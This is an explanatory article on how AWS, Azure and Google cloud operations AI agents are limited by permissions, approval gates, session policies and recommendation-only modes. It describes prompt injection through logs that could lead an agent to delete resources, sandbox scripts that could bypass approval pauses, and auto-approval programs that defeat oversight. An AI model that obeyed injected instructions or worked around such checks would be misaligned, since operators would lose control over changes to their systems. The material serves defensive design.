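# When Cloud AI Agents Must Ask: Recommendation-Only Modes, Approval Clicks and Pre-Authorised Actions

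## What are cloud operations agents, and what can stand between them and a change?

A cloud operations agent is an AI system that reads a customer's cloud configuration and telemetry (the measurements, logs and alarms that running software produces), diagnoses faults, and proposes or makes changes. The customers are organisations that rent servers, databases and networks from a cloud provider. The operator is the person or team that runs those systems and configures the agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google each sell such an agent, and all three agents can start investigating a fault before any engineer has looked at it. The actions they may then take depend on the product and the operator's settings, and have changed more than once since late 2025.

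### The three products

AWS Ops Agent was called AWS DevOps Agent when AWS (2025) announced it in preview in December 2025 and when AWS (2026) made it generally available the following March. The product page still used the old name in June 2026. AWS later presented the new name at its re:Invent conference, which MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* covered, and by early December the page's heading was "AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent)". Almost everything written about the product therefore calls it DevOps Agent. An operator sets up an "Agent Space", which, AWS explains, fixes which accounts and outside tools the agent can reach. The agent then uses monitoring systems, code repositories and deployment pipelines to find the cause of an incident, and it can post its findings to a ticket or a chat channel.

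Microsoft's counterpart is Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering, the branch of software engineering that keeps large services running. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent Preview*, in a copy from January 2026, describes the agent as managing all Azure services, from virtual machines to databases, through the same command-line tool and programming interfaces that engineers use. However, Microsoft blocks deletions and any command that touches its store of passwords and keys. The agent takes incidents from alerting systems such as PagerDuty and can also run routine jobs on a schedule.

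Google's Gemini Cloud Assist covers more than fault repair. As of August 2026, Google Cloud describes it as a group of cooperating agents that help customers design, deploy, troubleshoot and optimise their systems. Its Investigations feature reads logs, metrics and configuration, pursues several hypotheses in parallel and can trace a fault into the application's code. An operator can set an alert to start an investigation in the background, so that a preliminary diagnosis and recommended next steps are ready when an engineer arrives.

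### One fault, from alarm to repair

In April 2026 AWS published a demonstration that anyone with an AWS account can repeat. It uses a small web service that runs on one virtual server and has a MySQL database behind it. A security group, which is a set of firewall rules, protects the database, and one of its rules lets the web service connect on port 3306, the port MySQL uses. The engineer creates the fault by deleting that rule. Security groups drop unmatched traffic without sending a refusal, so the web service's connection attempts time out. Its other health checks still pass because none of them uses port 3306.

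The failed check sets off an alarm in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. A short program turns the alarm into a signed message and sends it to the agent, which verifies the signature and starts investigating. An operator can instead leave the alarm unconnected, so that the agent investigates only when somebody asks it to.

The agent first checks the database and finds it healthy, with zero connections. It then searches the account's log of past operations and finds a call to RevokeSecurityGroupIngress, which removes an inbound firewall rule. The log shows who made the call and that it happened 15 seconds before the alarm. The agent uses a map of dependencies between resources to link the rule to the web service, and names the deleted rule as the root cause. All of these steps only read data, and each requires the operator to have given the agent read access. Without access to the log,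 the agent would have found a healthy database with no connections and had to guess why.

The agent then writes a mitigation plan, with steps for ending the incident, checking the result and undoing the change. For this fault, the main step is a command that restores the rule. In April 2026, the AWS agent always stopped at this point. AWS wrote that "any remediation steps still require human action", so an engineer had to read the plan and run the command.

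Up to this point, nothing in the customer's systems has changed. Running the command is a write action, an operation that changes a cloud resource, such as restarting, resizing, reconfiguring or deleting it. On 25 August 2026 AWS gave its agent the ability to perform some write actions, which is off by default according to AWS's *What's new*. Three days later, in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026), an engineer on the Classmethod developer blog, repeated the demonstration with the ability switched on. The agent diagnosed the deleted firewall rule and wrote its plan as before. Takayama told it to go ahead, but the repair failed because adding an inbound firewall rule was not on AWS's list of operations the agent may perform.

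Takayama then tried another fault from the same demonstration, a deleted network route that had carried the web service's traffic to the internet. Adding a route was on the list, so the agent asked for approval. Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the service recovered. This was one person's trial in the feature's first week, and AWS can add to its list at any time, so the firewall result may not hold after August 2026. The repair depended on four things: a setting that is off by default, a list that AWS controls, the permissions the operator had granted, and a person's click. According to AWS's *Document history*, since 2 December 2026 operators have also been able to run a plan one stage at a time, stop it partway and roll changes back.

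### Identity, role, permission and audit log

Every change to a cloud system, whether a person or a program makes it, is a request sent over the network to the provider. The provider decides whether to carry it out by checking who sent it and what that sender is allowed to do.

The "who" is an identity, a name that the requester can prove. Some identities belong to one person. A role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily to do a job. A permission is what an identity is technically able to do. Operators normally write permissions in a policy, a document that lists operations and the resources they may act on.

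AWS's agent, for example, investigates using a role with read-only permissions. Only the agent service can assume this role, and only for Agent Spaces in the customer's own account. The read-only permissions fit AWS's December 2025 advice that operators avoid granting the agent any permission to modify or delete resources. For write actions, the operator now registers a separate action role, which sets the outer limit of what the agent can change in an account. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* distinguishes the agent's permissions on the customer's systems from the permissions that govern what engineers can do in the agent's console.

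The other two providers also give the agent its own identity. Azure creates a "managed identity" for each agent and starts it with Reader access, which doesn't allow it to take actions. Gemini Cloud Assist uses a dedicated service account for background work instead of the user's personal credentials. AWS has since gone further with a product called IAM for Agents, which assigns a verifiable identity to every agent and sub-agent, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

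Separate identities matter largely because of the audit log, the provider's record of who did what and when. On AWS the log is CloudTrail, which AWS describes as recording API activity (requests of the kind just described) across an account. CloudTrail supplied the decisive clue about the deleted firewall rule. AWS also records the agent's activity there and attributes each approved action to the operator who approved it. An audit log lets an operator find out afterwards what happened and under whose name, but it doesn't prevent anything.

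### Why permission and approval are separate conditions

Approval is a decision that a particular action should go ahead. It is separate from permission, and an agent can have either without the other.

The action role in Takayama's trial used AWS's ready-made *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, which allows nearly every operation outside the services that manage identities, credentials and accounts. The agent therefore had permission to add the missing network route as soon as its investigation ended, but the route stayed missing until Takayama pressed Approve. If the operator replaced this with a narrower custom policy that left out route changes, the agent could propose the same repair and the engineer on duty could approve it, but the request would fail because, as Takayama points out, an approval cannot supply a permission that the role lacks.

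The two conditions are also enforced in different places. AWS describes its policy as being for "operator-approved" changes, but the policy's rules contain no condition about approval. The agent service pauses to ask for approval before it acts. (AWS also narrows the role to the approved operation while the action runs.) An operator who wants to be sure that something never happens should therefore withhold the permission rather than count on an approver to refuse every time. The drawback is that a missing permission also blocks the agent when the change is the right one.

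### Three arrangements

Once an agent has a repair in mind, operators have three basic ways of arranging what happens next.

In recommendation-only mode, the agent investigates and writes a repair plan, and a person or another system carries it out. AWS's agent worked this way in April 2026. AWS has published a design in which a finished mitigation plan triggers a small program that passes the plan to Kiro CLI, a coding agent. Kiro then checks out the customer's code repository, works on the code and pushes changes back without human involvement. Whether a person reviews the result before it reaches production depends on how the team has set up its repository, so recommendation-only mode does not by itself guarantee human review.

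An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. Takayama's network route went through one. On AWS, each approval covers a single request, so the agent has to ask again for the next write. Programs submit the decision in a data format called *ApprovalAction*, which has a field that ties the decision to one paused operation.

An action class is a group of operations covered by one rule, such as reads, restarts, deletions or permission changes. A pre-authorised class is one that the operator has allowed in advance, so the agent can run its actions without a fresh approval. For example, if an operator has already allowed the agent to restart web servers, it can restart one at three in the morning without waking anyone. Azure SRE Agent offers this through its Autonomous run mode. Microsoft suggests that operators begin in Review mode, where the agent proposes actions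 and a person approves them, and switch once they are "confident in the pattern".

In practice, one agent usually works under more than one of these arrangements. In the database example, nobody approved the search of the audit log. AWS makes read-only actions available by default, so they are in effect pre-authorised, though most operators would never think of them that way. The current disagreement is over how far pre-authorisation should extend to write actions.

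### Standard changes, normal changes and scripted runbooks

IT departments were sorting changes in this way long before they had agents. The best-known scheme comes from ITIL, guidance on running IT services that originated in the British government in the 1980s. ITIL calls a change "standard" when it is low-risk, well understood and fully documented. The organisation assesses the risk when it first writes the procedure, and staff can then carry it out without new authorisation. A "normal" change needs assessment and authorisation each time. Emergency changes, which must be made quickly, often to end an incident, go through a faster version of the same assessment and authorisation.

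A pre-authorised class clearly derives from the standard change. The approval gate is harder to classify. It resembles a normal change in that a person decides every case, but when an on-call engineer reads a one-line command during an outage and clicks Approve, the decision is much closer to authorising an emergency change, with whatever scrutiny the situation allows.

Scripted runbooks are the closer technical predecessor. A runbook is a written procedure for an operational task, and a scripted one can be run by a computer. AWS offers one for the fault in the demonstration. It confirms that the database is available, then inspects the security group rules, network access lists and route tables. Approval gates are also an old feature of cloud automation. AWS's runbook system has an approval step, aws:approve, which an author can insert anywhere in a script to halt it until designated people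 approve or reject.

An approver can know less beforehand about what an agent will do than about what a script will do. The script is already written, so the approver can read what will run after the pause. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. Microsoft presents this as the selling point, since scripts are rigid, while an agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another. That flexibility weakens the reasoning behind ITIL's standard change, where advance authorisation applies to a documented procedure. An operator who pre-authorises a class of actions for an agent authorises a kind of operation and leaves the model to choose the moment and the target.

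Restoring the deleted firewall rule could do harm, even though it looks like an ideal standard change that takes one command, restores the state of a minute ago and is simple to undo. The agent could see from the audit log who had deleted the rule and when, but not why. If a security engineer had closed the port to cut off an intruder, restoring the rule would let the intruder back in. A class of standard changes broad enough to include "add an inbound firewall rule" would also include opening the database to the whole internet.

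## How did the providers launch agents that investigate but change nothing?

Of the three providers, only AWS launched an agent that could not repair a customer's systems. Microsoft's 2025 preview could already make changes if the operator chose a setting that allowed them. Google promised that its background investigations would change nothing, but they were part of a product that could make changes in other ways.

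### AWS: preview in December 2025, general availability in March 2026

AWS opened a free public preview of the agent on 2 December 2025, during its re:Invent conference. The agent ran only in AWS's Northern Virginia region but could investigate applications anywhere. AWS wrote that it "guides teams to rapid resolution", meaning that teams had to fix the problems themselves.

Permissions were one limit on what the agent could do. In its guide to limiting the agent's access, AWS told operators to list individual read operations instead of granting access to a whole service. One sample policy allows eight operations, which fetch metrics, alarms, log entries and descriptions of servers and functions. Other samples confine the agent to functions whose names begin with "production-", to servers with a production tag, or to two named regions. AWS warned that an agent too restricted to see the supporting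 network or database may miss a fault that starts there. For Kubernetes, a common system for running software in containers, AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes an equivalent arrangement, in which the agent gets a ready-made view-only policy for each cluster.

The agent also lacked write tools. A model can act on a cloud account only through tools run by the software around it. As of June 2026, AWS stated that the agent's tools could not change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases, and that the agent's internal access controls applied even if the operator had granted broader permissions. If an operator carelessly gave the agent's role permission to delete databases, the tools AWS supplied could not use that permission.

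AWS presented the agent's lack of write tools as a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will later read. The agent constantly reads logs and resource tags, and outsiders can influence some of that text. For instance, a web server may log whatever a visitor sends it. If a log entry leads the model to try to delete a database, the attempt fails because the model has no tool for deleting it.

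The no-write rule had exceptions at launch. The agent could write its findings into a ServiceNow ticket or a Slack channel, and AWS let engineers open a support case, prefilled with the agent's findings, in one click. These actions don't alter a server, but they do send information to other people and systems, and some companies run automation that starts when a ticket arrives.

Customers could also open a larger gap themselves, because AWS let them connect their own tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to other software. AWS warned that such tools might lack the controls on AWS's own tools, and told customers to permit only read-only actions. A customer who ignored this and connected a tool for restarting servers could have let the "read-only" agent restart them.

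AWS DevOps Agent still couldn't make repairs when it became generally available. AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability* puts the end of the preview at 30 March 2026 and tells customers to replace the old permission policies with new ones. It also tells them to give the investigation role one permission beyond reading, which lets it create another role for Resource Explorer, the AWS service that finds a customer's resources. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) described the product as helping to "automate operational tasks", which a reader could easily have taken to include repairs.

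Over the following months AWS widened what the agent could read. Takayama found that every permission update before 25 August 2026 extended read access only. Some ways of reading data involve a write, so a strict read-only rule keeps some evidence from the agent. In a test described in Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026), the agent could start a query in Athena, an AWS service for searching stored data, but could not retrieve the answer. Athena writes its results to a storage bucket, and the agent lacked permission to write there.

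### What a mitigation plan contains

The agent could not repair anything, so its main product was the mitigation plan. The plan includes steps for an engineer and, according to AWS, instructions that another AI agent can carry out. The agent may suggest rolling back a code change that has overloaded a database table, or raising a function's limit if a surge of traffic has exceeded it.

*AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript published by Kazuya, records a talk from the day after the launch in which an AWS engineer broke his own application on stage. The application was a set of web services for controlling robots, one of which kept a cache of recently used data. The engineer added a timestamp to each cached record, but the code that read the records could not handle the extra field. Requests that found their data in the cache began to fail, while requests that went to the main database succeeded.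 The agent detected this difference, matched it to the new code and identified the deployment as the cause.

Its plan was to return to the previous version, in five stages:

- **Prepare:** gather everything needed for the change before touching production.
- **Pre-validate:** check that the situation is still the same. A colleague may have rolled the code back already.
- **Apply:** rerun the last good deployment in GitHub Actions, the service that had deployed the faulty code.
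- **Post-validate:** run commands that show whether the old version is going out and the errors are falling.
- **Roll back:** if the change makes things worse, put the newer version back and think again.

The engineer did all of this himself. He found the last good deployment, reran its jobs and watched the errors clear in his monitoring tool. The plan also contained a specification for the permanent fix, which was to correct the code that read the cache and add tests. Once the service was healthy, he pasted the specification into Kiro, AWS's coding tool.

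Pre-validation matters because a plan starts to go out of date as soon as the agent finishes it. Stakpak's *AWS DevOps Agent Review* (2026) followed a plan for an application with three faults: a wrong container image, a faulty health check and resource limits that were too low. Under the plan, the engineer had to verify the server, log in to it and confirm that the services were still failing before making any repair.

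The undo stage cannot fully reverse every action. In another demonstration from the same talk, the engineer damaged the cache on one server by deleting files. The agent recommended terminating that server and letting AWS start a replacement, and it chose a command that shuts the server down gracefully. A terminated server cannot be restarted, so "rollback" here meant restoring the group of servers to a healthy state by other means. Any data held only on the old server would have been lost.

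A well-presented plan can also be wrong. AWS Fundamentals tested the agent on a function whose settings named a database table that did not exist. The function's permission policy named the real table, so every request failed with an access error. The agent traced the mismatch to the exact code commit, then recommended changing the policy to match the wrong name. An engineer who followed that advice would have replaced an "access denied" error with a "not found" error. In recommendation-only mode, a person can catch such a mistake before it reaches production, but only if they check the reasoning as well as the commands.

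### From plan to production through Kiro CLI

Recommendation-only mode restricts only the agent that writes the plan. AWS's published design for connecting that agent to Kiro CLI takes a plan almost all the way to production without involving an engineer.

When the agent finishes a plan, AWS emits an event called "Mitigation Completed". A small program then fetches the plan and puts it in a queue, which starts a build server (a temporary machine that works on code). The build server turns the plan into a written prompt, creates a new branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and starts Kiro on that branch. Kiro edits either the application's code or the template that defines its servers and network.

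Nobody is present to approve each step Kiro takes, so the build server pre-approves its tools for reading, writing, searching and running shell commands. AWS describes this as following least privilege, the principle of granting no more access than a job needs. That description seems generous, since a shell can run any command that the build server's permissions allow.

AWS restricts Kiro with a steering file, a set of standing instructions kept alongside the code. The file limits each repair to three files and forbids deletions, new files and new dependencies. Kiro may not edit certain files, including the steering files themselves, and must change nothing if the prompt is ambiguous. These are instructions to a model, which may not follow them, so the build server also checks some of them with ordinary code. Before it saves Kiro's changes, it counts the files, looks for protected ones and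 checks the syntax. AWS describes no such check for the ambiguity rule, and it is hard to see how a simple program could perform one.

If the checks pass, the build server opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the new branch into the main code). The request shows the changed lines, the agent's reasoning and a reference to the original incident. A developer reviews the request, and merging it starts the normal deployment pipeline, which puts the change into production.

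Suppose an alarm goes off because a server is too small. The operations agent recommends a larger one, Kiro edits the server size in the template, a developer approves the change and the pipeline replaces the server. The operations agent has no permission to resize anything, but its recommendation still leads to a larger server, and the developer's review is the only manual step.

AWS calls this review deliberate and says "a human makes the final deployment decision". A pull request gives the reviewer more information than a button beside a single command, because it shows which lines will change. But the agent bases both the repair and the attached explanation on the same diagnosis. If it has blamed the wrong component, as it did in the AWS Fundamentals test, the reviewer will read a persuasive but mistaken explanation.

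The design also weakens AWS's original defence against prompt injection. An attacker who influences the diagnosis through a log entry can't make the operations agent change a server, but the resulting plan becomes part of the prompt for Kiro, which has write tools. The build server's checks and the reviewer then have to stop the attack. An operator who copies this design should therefore make sure the build server's own identity can't merge its changes into the main code.

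### Azure: a 2025 preview that could already act

Microsoft opened Azure SRE Agent to a restricted list of customers in 2025. They had to create the agent in Azure's Sweden Central region, although it could monitor resources in any region. The product became generally available in March 2026.

Microsoft's *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)* describes three modes. In Read-only mode, the agent inspected applications and advised on what to do. In Review mode, it waited for a person's approval before acting, and in Autonomous mode it acted without approval. Microsoft's setup steps told customers to select Review, so the preview was recommendation-only just for those who chose Read-only instead.

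The guide opens by stating that any action the agent takes for the customer requires approval, but then describes a mode in which no action needs approval. The opening statement probably describes the recommended setup.

In Read-only mode, the agent held Azure's Reader role for most services, but in "limited instances" it held contributor access, which normally allows changes, solely to read configuration data. For those services, the agent's permissions would not have prevented changes, so something else in the product had to. Microsoft's guide does not specify what. An operator who needed a firm guarantee would have had to check the agent's roles service by service.

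The reverse mismatch was also possible. As Microsoft described it, an Autonomous agent could have only reader access to a service, which would have left it unable to change anything there.

### Google: investigations that run in the background

Google offered Cloud Assist investigations before it let them start automatically. From 10 April 2026, only customers who had a Premium Support contract or had requested access could create and run them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*. Other customers could still view the results of earlier investigations.

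On 22 April Google put "proactive agents" into private preview for Premium Support customers. These agents start an investigation when an alert fires or spending rises unexpectedly. Google says the investigations "don't modify or make any changes to your environment". An administrator has to enable the feature and set up the agent's identity.

The rule covers only Gemini Cloud Assist's background investigations. On the same day, Bachman and Envid (2026), in *Gemini Cloud Assist*, advertised automated infrastructure operations through gcloud, kubectl and Terraform, which engineers use to change cloud systems. Google may be distinguishing work that a person is directing from work that starts while nobody is watching. That would be sensible, but Google doesn't explain the choice in either announcement.

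Google shows the findings in its console and also delivers them through Eventarc, a service that passes events from one program to another. A customer could therefore connect a finding to a program that makes changes, much as AWS did with Kiro. The investigation would still comply with Google's rule, because the other program would make the change.

### Why some barriers are stronger than others

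The strongest barrier the providers used was to withhold permissions from the agent. The cloud's own access system then refuses the request, whether it resulted from a misread log, an attacker's instructions or bad reasoning. The barrier fails if somebody grants too broad a role, as Microsoft did deliberately for a few services in Read-only mode.

Leaving out write tools also prevents changes whatever the model tries to do, but the customer has to rely on the provider's account of which tools exist. The provider can add a write tool in an update. A general-purpose tool such as a shell, or a tool that the customer connects, can undo the restriction entirely. AWS both left out write tools and gave the agent read-only permissions, so a mistake in one of these safeguards would not have been enough to let the agent change a server.

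A required approval is a weaker safeguard because the agent already has the tools and permission to make changes. Azure's Review mode relied on the product to pause at the right moment and on a person to recognise a bad proposal. Even when the pause worked, the person could still approve a harmful change.

An instruction to the model is the weakest kind of limit, because the model has to follow it every time and may also read contrary instructions in logs and tickets. No provider described its launch limit as resting on an instruction alone, but customers can easily write such instructions and mistake them for controls. Google, for example, began letting administrators add standing instructions to Gemini Cloud Assist the same day it announced background investigations. An instruction there never to change production might well influence the agent, but it wouldn't remove any of the agent's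 permissions.

Google's no-change rule is hard to rank because Google does not say in its announcements what enforces it. A customer can partly resolve this uncertainty by giving the background agent's identity read-only roles, so that Google Cloud's access system blocks any attempt to change a resource under that identity.

### The reasons the providers gave

AWS gave the most specific reason for withholding write tools, prompt injection. An injected instruction can produce a plausible proposal that a tired engineer may approve, which explains why AWS left the tools out altogether instead of merely asking for approval. The speaker in Kazuya's transcript gave a more practical reason for the careful stages of a mitigation plan, which is that the engineer is about to change production at short notice and needs to review each step. AWS made its security argument before it added optional write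 actions in August 2026, so the argument no longer describes an agent whose operator has switched them on.

Microsoft required approval "to ensure accuracy and control", but did not say how accurate the agent was or what kind of error approval was meant to prevent. Google gave no reason for barring its agent from making changes.

CloudKeeper, a vendor that explored the AWS agent, called it a decision-support system and said AWS had designed it to be "enterprise-safe and compliant", among other things. This is CloudKeeper's reading of the product, not an explanation from AWS, though large customers probably did find a read-only agent easier to accept. CloudKeeper also wrote that a person has to start each investigation, but according to AWS's launch announcement the agent begins when an alert comes in, so CloudKeeper may have been describing one particular setup.

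Neither AWS's December announcement nor the accompanying launch post mentions a plan to use the read-only period as a trial run for write actions. The order of events could still suggest one, since AWS added write actions less than nine months after the preview opened.

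## What happens in AWS between a click on Approve and a change?

The write actions that AWS gave its agent on 25 August 2026 are called "directed actions" in the documentation and "agent actions" in the console. AWS defines a directed action as an operation that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform, so a finished mitigation plan waits until somebody asks the agent to run it. When the agent reaches a write, it stops again and asks for approval, so the fault stays unrepaired if nobody is available to request the run and approve the write.

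### Two settings before the first change

An administrator has to change two settings before the agent can write anything. Administrators connect accounts and set permissions in the AWS management console, while operations teams work with the agent day to day in a separate web app.

The first setting is the action role, which AWS also calls the "elevated role" in its documentation. The administrator registers it separately for each AWS account. Takayama let the console create the role, and its status changed from unconfigured to "Active". The second setting is a switch on the Settings tab that turns on agent actions.

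The switch affects only accounts that have an action role, so a cautious operator can easily try the feature. If a company has connected a test account and a production account, it can register a role in only the test account. The agent can then repair things there but still can't change AWS resources in production.

A role also needs a trust policy, which lists who may use the role and under what conditions. On 14 October AWS published a template for creating the action role through CloudFormation, its tool for building resources from a written description. The template's trust policy includes three required operations of the Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials, and AWS notes that directed actions "no longer fail at credential time" as a result. Presumably, some operators who had written the trust policy themselves had clicked Approve and the action had failed. The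 template also guards against the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a trusted service to use its access on the outsider's behalf.

### From a request to a change

Once both settings are in place, a change goes through these steps:

1. The operator asks the agent, in chat, to run a mitigation plan or make a particular change.
2. The agent prepares a call to one of its tools. In Takayama's trial the tool was named use_aws.
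3. The agent service pauses the call and sends the operator an approval request.
4. The operator approves or rejects it, and the decision goes back to the service.
5. If the operator has approved, the agent gets temporary credentials for the action role. A session policy narrows them to the approved operation and resources.
6. The call runs with those credentials, and AWS's access system checks it like any other request.

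The agent can write and run code in a sandbox (an isolated computer that AWS provides for it), so it could otherwise use a script to bypass the pause. AWS prevented this in July 2026, before it introduced directed actions, by limiting calls from the sandbox to read-only operations.

According to AWS's documentation, the operator's decision reaches the service as an *ApprovalAction* record with five fields. Three identify the paused tool call, the approval request and the paused run to resume. The fourth holds the decision, which can only be APPROVED or REJECTED, and the fifth can hold the text of the button the operator pressed.

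An approver can't use this record to edit the action. An engineer who agrees that a route is missing, but wants it in a different route table, has to reject the request and ask again. Rejecting it also resumes the agent, which may then make another proposal. The format also has no field for a deadline. Unless the service applies its own deadline, an engineer could approve a request that made sense twenty minutes ago but no longer does.

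The record does not show whether a person made the decision. AWS includes the format in its programming kits for C++, Java and Ruby, so a customer could probably write a program that approves every request. That would in effect pre-authorise every change the agent can make. The audit log would still list an approver for each change, but the approver would be whichever identity the program used.

### Why AWS calls the role a ceiling

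An operation can go ahead only if the action role allows it, AWS has it on a list of supported actions, the session policy covers it, and somebody approves it.

AWS calls the role a ceiling because the agent never works with all of the role's permissions. The AWS user guide, as quoted by Takayama, describes the role as "not a standing grant". For each approved action, the agent gets some of the role's permissions, and the session policy determines which ones.

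Session policies are an older AWS feature. AWS introduced them so that several people could share one role and still have different permissions. Whoever takes on the role can attach an extra policy that applies only to that session. AWS is explicit that a session policy limits permissions and does not grant any. The result is an intersection:

**what the agent can do in a session = what the role allows ∩ what the session policy allows**

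Suppose the role allows the agent to add network routes and stop servers, and an engineer approves a new route. The session policy covers only adding a route to that route table. If the model then tries to stop a server with the same credentials, perhaps because a log entry contained a malicious instruction, AWS denies the request. A session policy also can't add permissions that the role lacks, so one that covered stopping servers would have no effect if the role didn't allow it.

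The agent can put an operation in a session policy only if it is on the list of supported operations that AWS maintains. AWS writes that "the agent composes the session policy", which leaves open whether the language model helps write it. Even if it does, it can't add operations that aren't on the list. AWS also refuses some operations, including deletions, even when the role allows them and the operator has approved them.

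A session policy can't always match exactly what the engineer saw on the screen, because AWS policies name operations and resources but often can't fix every detail of a request. For a new route, the policy may be able to specify the route table but not where the route leads. The approval record probably covers this gap, since it identifies one paused call and the service resumes that call. If the service let the model write the call again after approval, the engineer might approve one route and get another.

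The credentials also expire. In its general advice on agent credentials, AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Takayama gives no duration for directed actions. The duration matters because an agent whose session outlasts the approved call can repeat the same operation on the same resource.

AWS had already applied this design to read access. Its documentation history shows that in May 2026 it described a session policy that limited the agent's permissions during investigations. Some permissions were available by default, operators could add others to the agent's role, and AWS blocked others entirely. Directed actions use the same arrangement for writes and add an approval.

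### The ready-made policy grew before launch

The role is the only one of these limits on the action itself that the operator controls in advance. AWS decides what is on the supported list, the service produces the session policy, and the approval comes during the incident. The role's permissions therefore matter more than the word "ceiling" might suggest.

When the console creates the role, it attaches AWS's own *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. The first version, which AWS created on 23 June 2026, allowed only ten operations, all of them writes. The agent could have used them to resize a group of servers, update a container service, modify a database, or change a function's settings. A few of the others affected only labels and monitoring. The most powerful was probably the one that updates a CloudFormation stack, because a stack is a group of resources and one update can change many of them.

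AWS replaced this with a second version on 19 August, six days before the launch. The new version, the one in Takayama's trial, instead allows everything except nine services. It also allows eight read-only operations from those nine services, such as listing roles and looking up the account's regions.

Because the policy allows everything outside its nine exclusions, it permits actions an operator might not think of, such as deletions and reading stored passwords. It applies to every resource in the account and also covers services that AWS hasn't launched yet. AWS maintains the policy and can change it again, and any change reaches every role that has the policy attached. An operator who attached the ten-operation version in June would have had the broad version by late August without doing anything.

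Takayama called this "a rather broad grant of permissions" compared with AWS's earlier care over what the agent could read. AWS gives no reason for the change on the policy's page, but the most likely one is to prevent permission errors. The ten operations in the June policy did not include adding a route or a firewall rule, so the role would have blocked both repairs that Takayama tried. An engineer who clicks Approve during an outage and gets a permission error loses time and learns that the agent can't help. A broad role should make such errors rare.

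The supported list and the session policy still restrict an agent that has the broad role, so the arrangement is less risky than the policy looks on its own. However, the operator then relies on AWS for nearly all of the restriction. If AWS adds an operation to its list, an agent with the ready-made policy can propose it immediately, and whoever is on call can approve it. An operator with a custom policy would have to add the operation first, and so could consider it when there is no incident to deal with.

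The user guide tells customers to scope the role to the actions they want the agent to take. An operator who wants the agent to repair routes could write a policy that allows it to add routes only in two named route tables. Approving a route in any other table would then have no effect. But somebody has to extend the policy whenever the system grows, and will probably discover an omission during an incident.

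### One role, two repairs

Takayama's two repairs show the effect of the supported list, because almost everything else was the same. In both cases, the same person gave the instructions, agent actions were turned on, and the role had the broad policy, which allowed both operations.

The service blocked authorize_security_group_ingress, an operation that adds an inbound firewall rule. Takayama then looked up the session policy in the AWS console, and the operation didn't seem to be in it.

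The successful repair restored a route to a NAT gateway, which lets servers without public addresses reach the internet. It needed the CreateRoute operation, and this time, before going ahead, Takayama checked that the session policy included it.

The table sets these two results beside two others that follow from AWS's rules but that Takayama did not test.

| Operation and role | Role allows it? | AWS supports it? | Operator approves? | Result |
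|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a route, ready-made policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | The route appears |
| Add an inbound firewall rule, ready-made policy | Yes | No | Makes no difference | Blocked |
| Add a route, custom policy without route changes | No | Yes | Yes | Fails when the call runs |
| Add a route, ready-made policy | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing changes |

Takayama reports no explanation from AWS for leaving out inbound firewall rules. Security is the obvious guess, since such a rule opens a way into a system, but a bad route can also do serious harm by cutting off a service or misdirecting its traffic. The omission is awkward for AWS because the deleted rule comes from its own published demonstration of the agent.

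The blocked repair shows that the agent will propose a fix it can't carry out. The fix was correct, but the obstacle appeared only when Takayama asked the agent to execute it. In a real outage, an engineer might wait for the agent to finish and then have to make the change by hand anyway. Takayama's second check suggests that operators can avoid this if, before an outage, they compare the session policy in the console with the repairs their team makes most often.

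### "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader"

In its description of the approval record, AWS gives three example values for the button field: "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject". The description doesn't explain how the first two differ. The button Takayama pressed in August was labelled just "Approve".

"Approve Exact" presumably covers the request as shown. "Approve Broader" could cover the same operation on more resources, or similar requests later in the same conversation. If it covers later requests, one click would temporarily pre-authorise a class of actions, which would be hard to reconcile with the AWS user guide's statement that every directed action requires approval when it runs. Approval for more resources would fit that statement better, provided the engineer could see which resources were included.

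In this format, both buttons would send the same decision, APPROVED, and AWS describes the button text as "auxiliary decision context". If the buttons differ in scope, the service probably identifies the engineer's choice from something else, such as a different identifier for each option. The labels may also be left over from a design that AWS dropped.

Until AWS explains the two buttons, an engineer who sees both should choose the exact one. To learn what the other does, an operator can press it in a test account and watch which changes the agent then makes without asking for approval.

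### Approving a whole stage

By mid-November 2026, AWS's permission reference for the agent included approvals that cover more than one tool call. Its ApprovalTarget setting has two values. TOOL_CALL covers a single tool call, as in Takayama's trial. PLAN covers a stage of a mitigation plan, or undoing that stage.

The reference sets no limit on how many operations a stage may contain. If a stage replaces three faulty settings, one approval may cover three writes. This saves the engineer two clicks, and the three changes may make sense only as a set. But it is also harder to approve the stage properly, because the engineer has to check every change before starting it. Whether fewer, larger approvals are an improvement depends partly on how well people judge such requests.

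Operators can control who gives each kind of approval. Messaging the agent and approving its actions require separate permissions, so a company could let junior engineers ask for a change but only senior ones approve it. It could also let an on-call engineer approve single calls but leave plan stages to somebody else, or restrict approvals to Agent Spaces with a particular tag, such as "test". Operators have to set up these restrictions themselves. In Takayama's trial, the same person asked for the change and approved it.

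The PLAN value covers both running a stage and undoing it, so an operator can't use this setting to let an engineer undo a stage without also letting that engineer run one. Stopping a plan has its own permission, which an operator could sensibly give to everyone on call, including people who aren't allowed to approve anything.

AWS's December documentation for these plans also covers "completing manual steps", so the engineer still has to do some parts of a plan. These may include operations outside the supported list. Coverage of that month's re:Invent conference does not suggest that AWS dropped the approval requirement. MarketBeat reported that the renamed agent can help resolve issues. It also mentioned AWS Greenlight, a product that AWS says uses automated reasoning to help keep agents within defined boundaries, but neither MarketBeat nor ITPro connects Greenlight with this agent's approvals.

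### Actions outside AWS

Directed actions also reach services that AWS doesn't run. On 20 November AWS published guidance on an expanded set of these actions for GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty, including the permissions each connection needs.

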